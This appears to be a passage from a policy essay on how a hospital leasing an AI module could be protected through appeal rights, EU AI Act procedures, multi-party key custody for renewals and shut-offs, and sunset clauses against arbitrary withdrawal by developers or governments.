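A right to notice and appeal would have helped in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and that nobody could tell why it had singled out one company. EU law formally offers more protection. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's product rules, including a statement of reasons and, except in urgent cases, a hearing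 before the decision. These rights belong to the provider, so the hospital would need its own right to notice and appeal in the lease contract.

A hearing takes longer than a dangerous module should stay in use, so it makes sense to pause the module first and hear the appeal during the pause. *Resourced Authority* treats a finding of harm as a claim that anyone affected can challenge, with an appeal to a slower and more trusted body. Gomes also proposes a public log that nobody can secretly alter, which would let outsiders see how often an issuer's emergencies turned out to be real.

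Unlike a contract alone, shared custody lets the hospital's lease continue if the developer goes bankrupt, because any three of the four remaining holders can keep renewing it. But nobody would be left to correct new faults, so these renewals should end after perhaps a year, which gives the hospital time to find a replacement. Gomes also proposes that a missed check-in reduce what the hardware can do instead of stopping it immediately. That suits a server that has lost its connection, but it should not apply to a module that the holders have withdrawn because it is dangerous.

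The lease could also state the only grounds for refusal, such as a confirmed safety fault or loss of regulatory approval, and exclude price disputes and foreign policy. Gomes adds sunset clauses, under which the controls themselves lapse unless the responsible bodies reapprove them. These limits would bind an issuer that respects its contracts, but not a government with legal power over the issuer. In June, the Commerce Department used powers that it had never applied to a model in this way.

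The location of the keys protects against government interference more than the wording of the lease does. If no country has three of the five key holders, no single government can block renewal or force a false one. Gomes likewise wants several parties to authorise any shut-off, and cites the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one person to agree. However, even a government with a sound safety case would then have to persuade holders abroad. The developer's home government could also still forbid it to supply corrections, leaving the hospital with a working module that nobody is allowed to repair.
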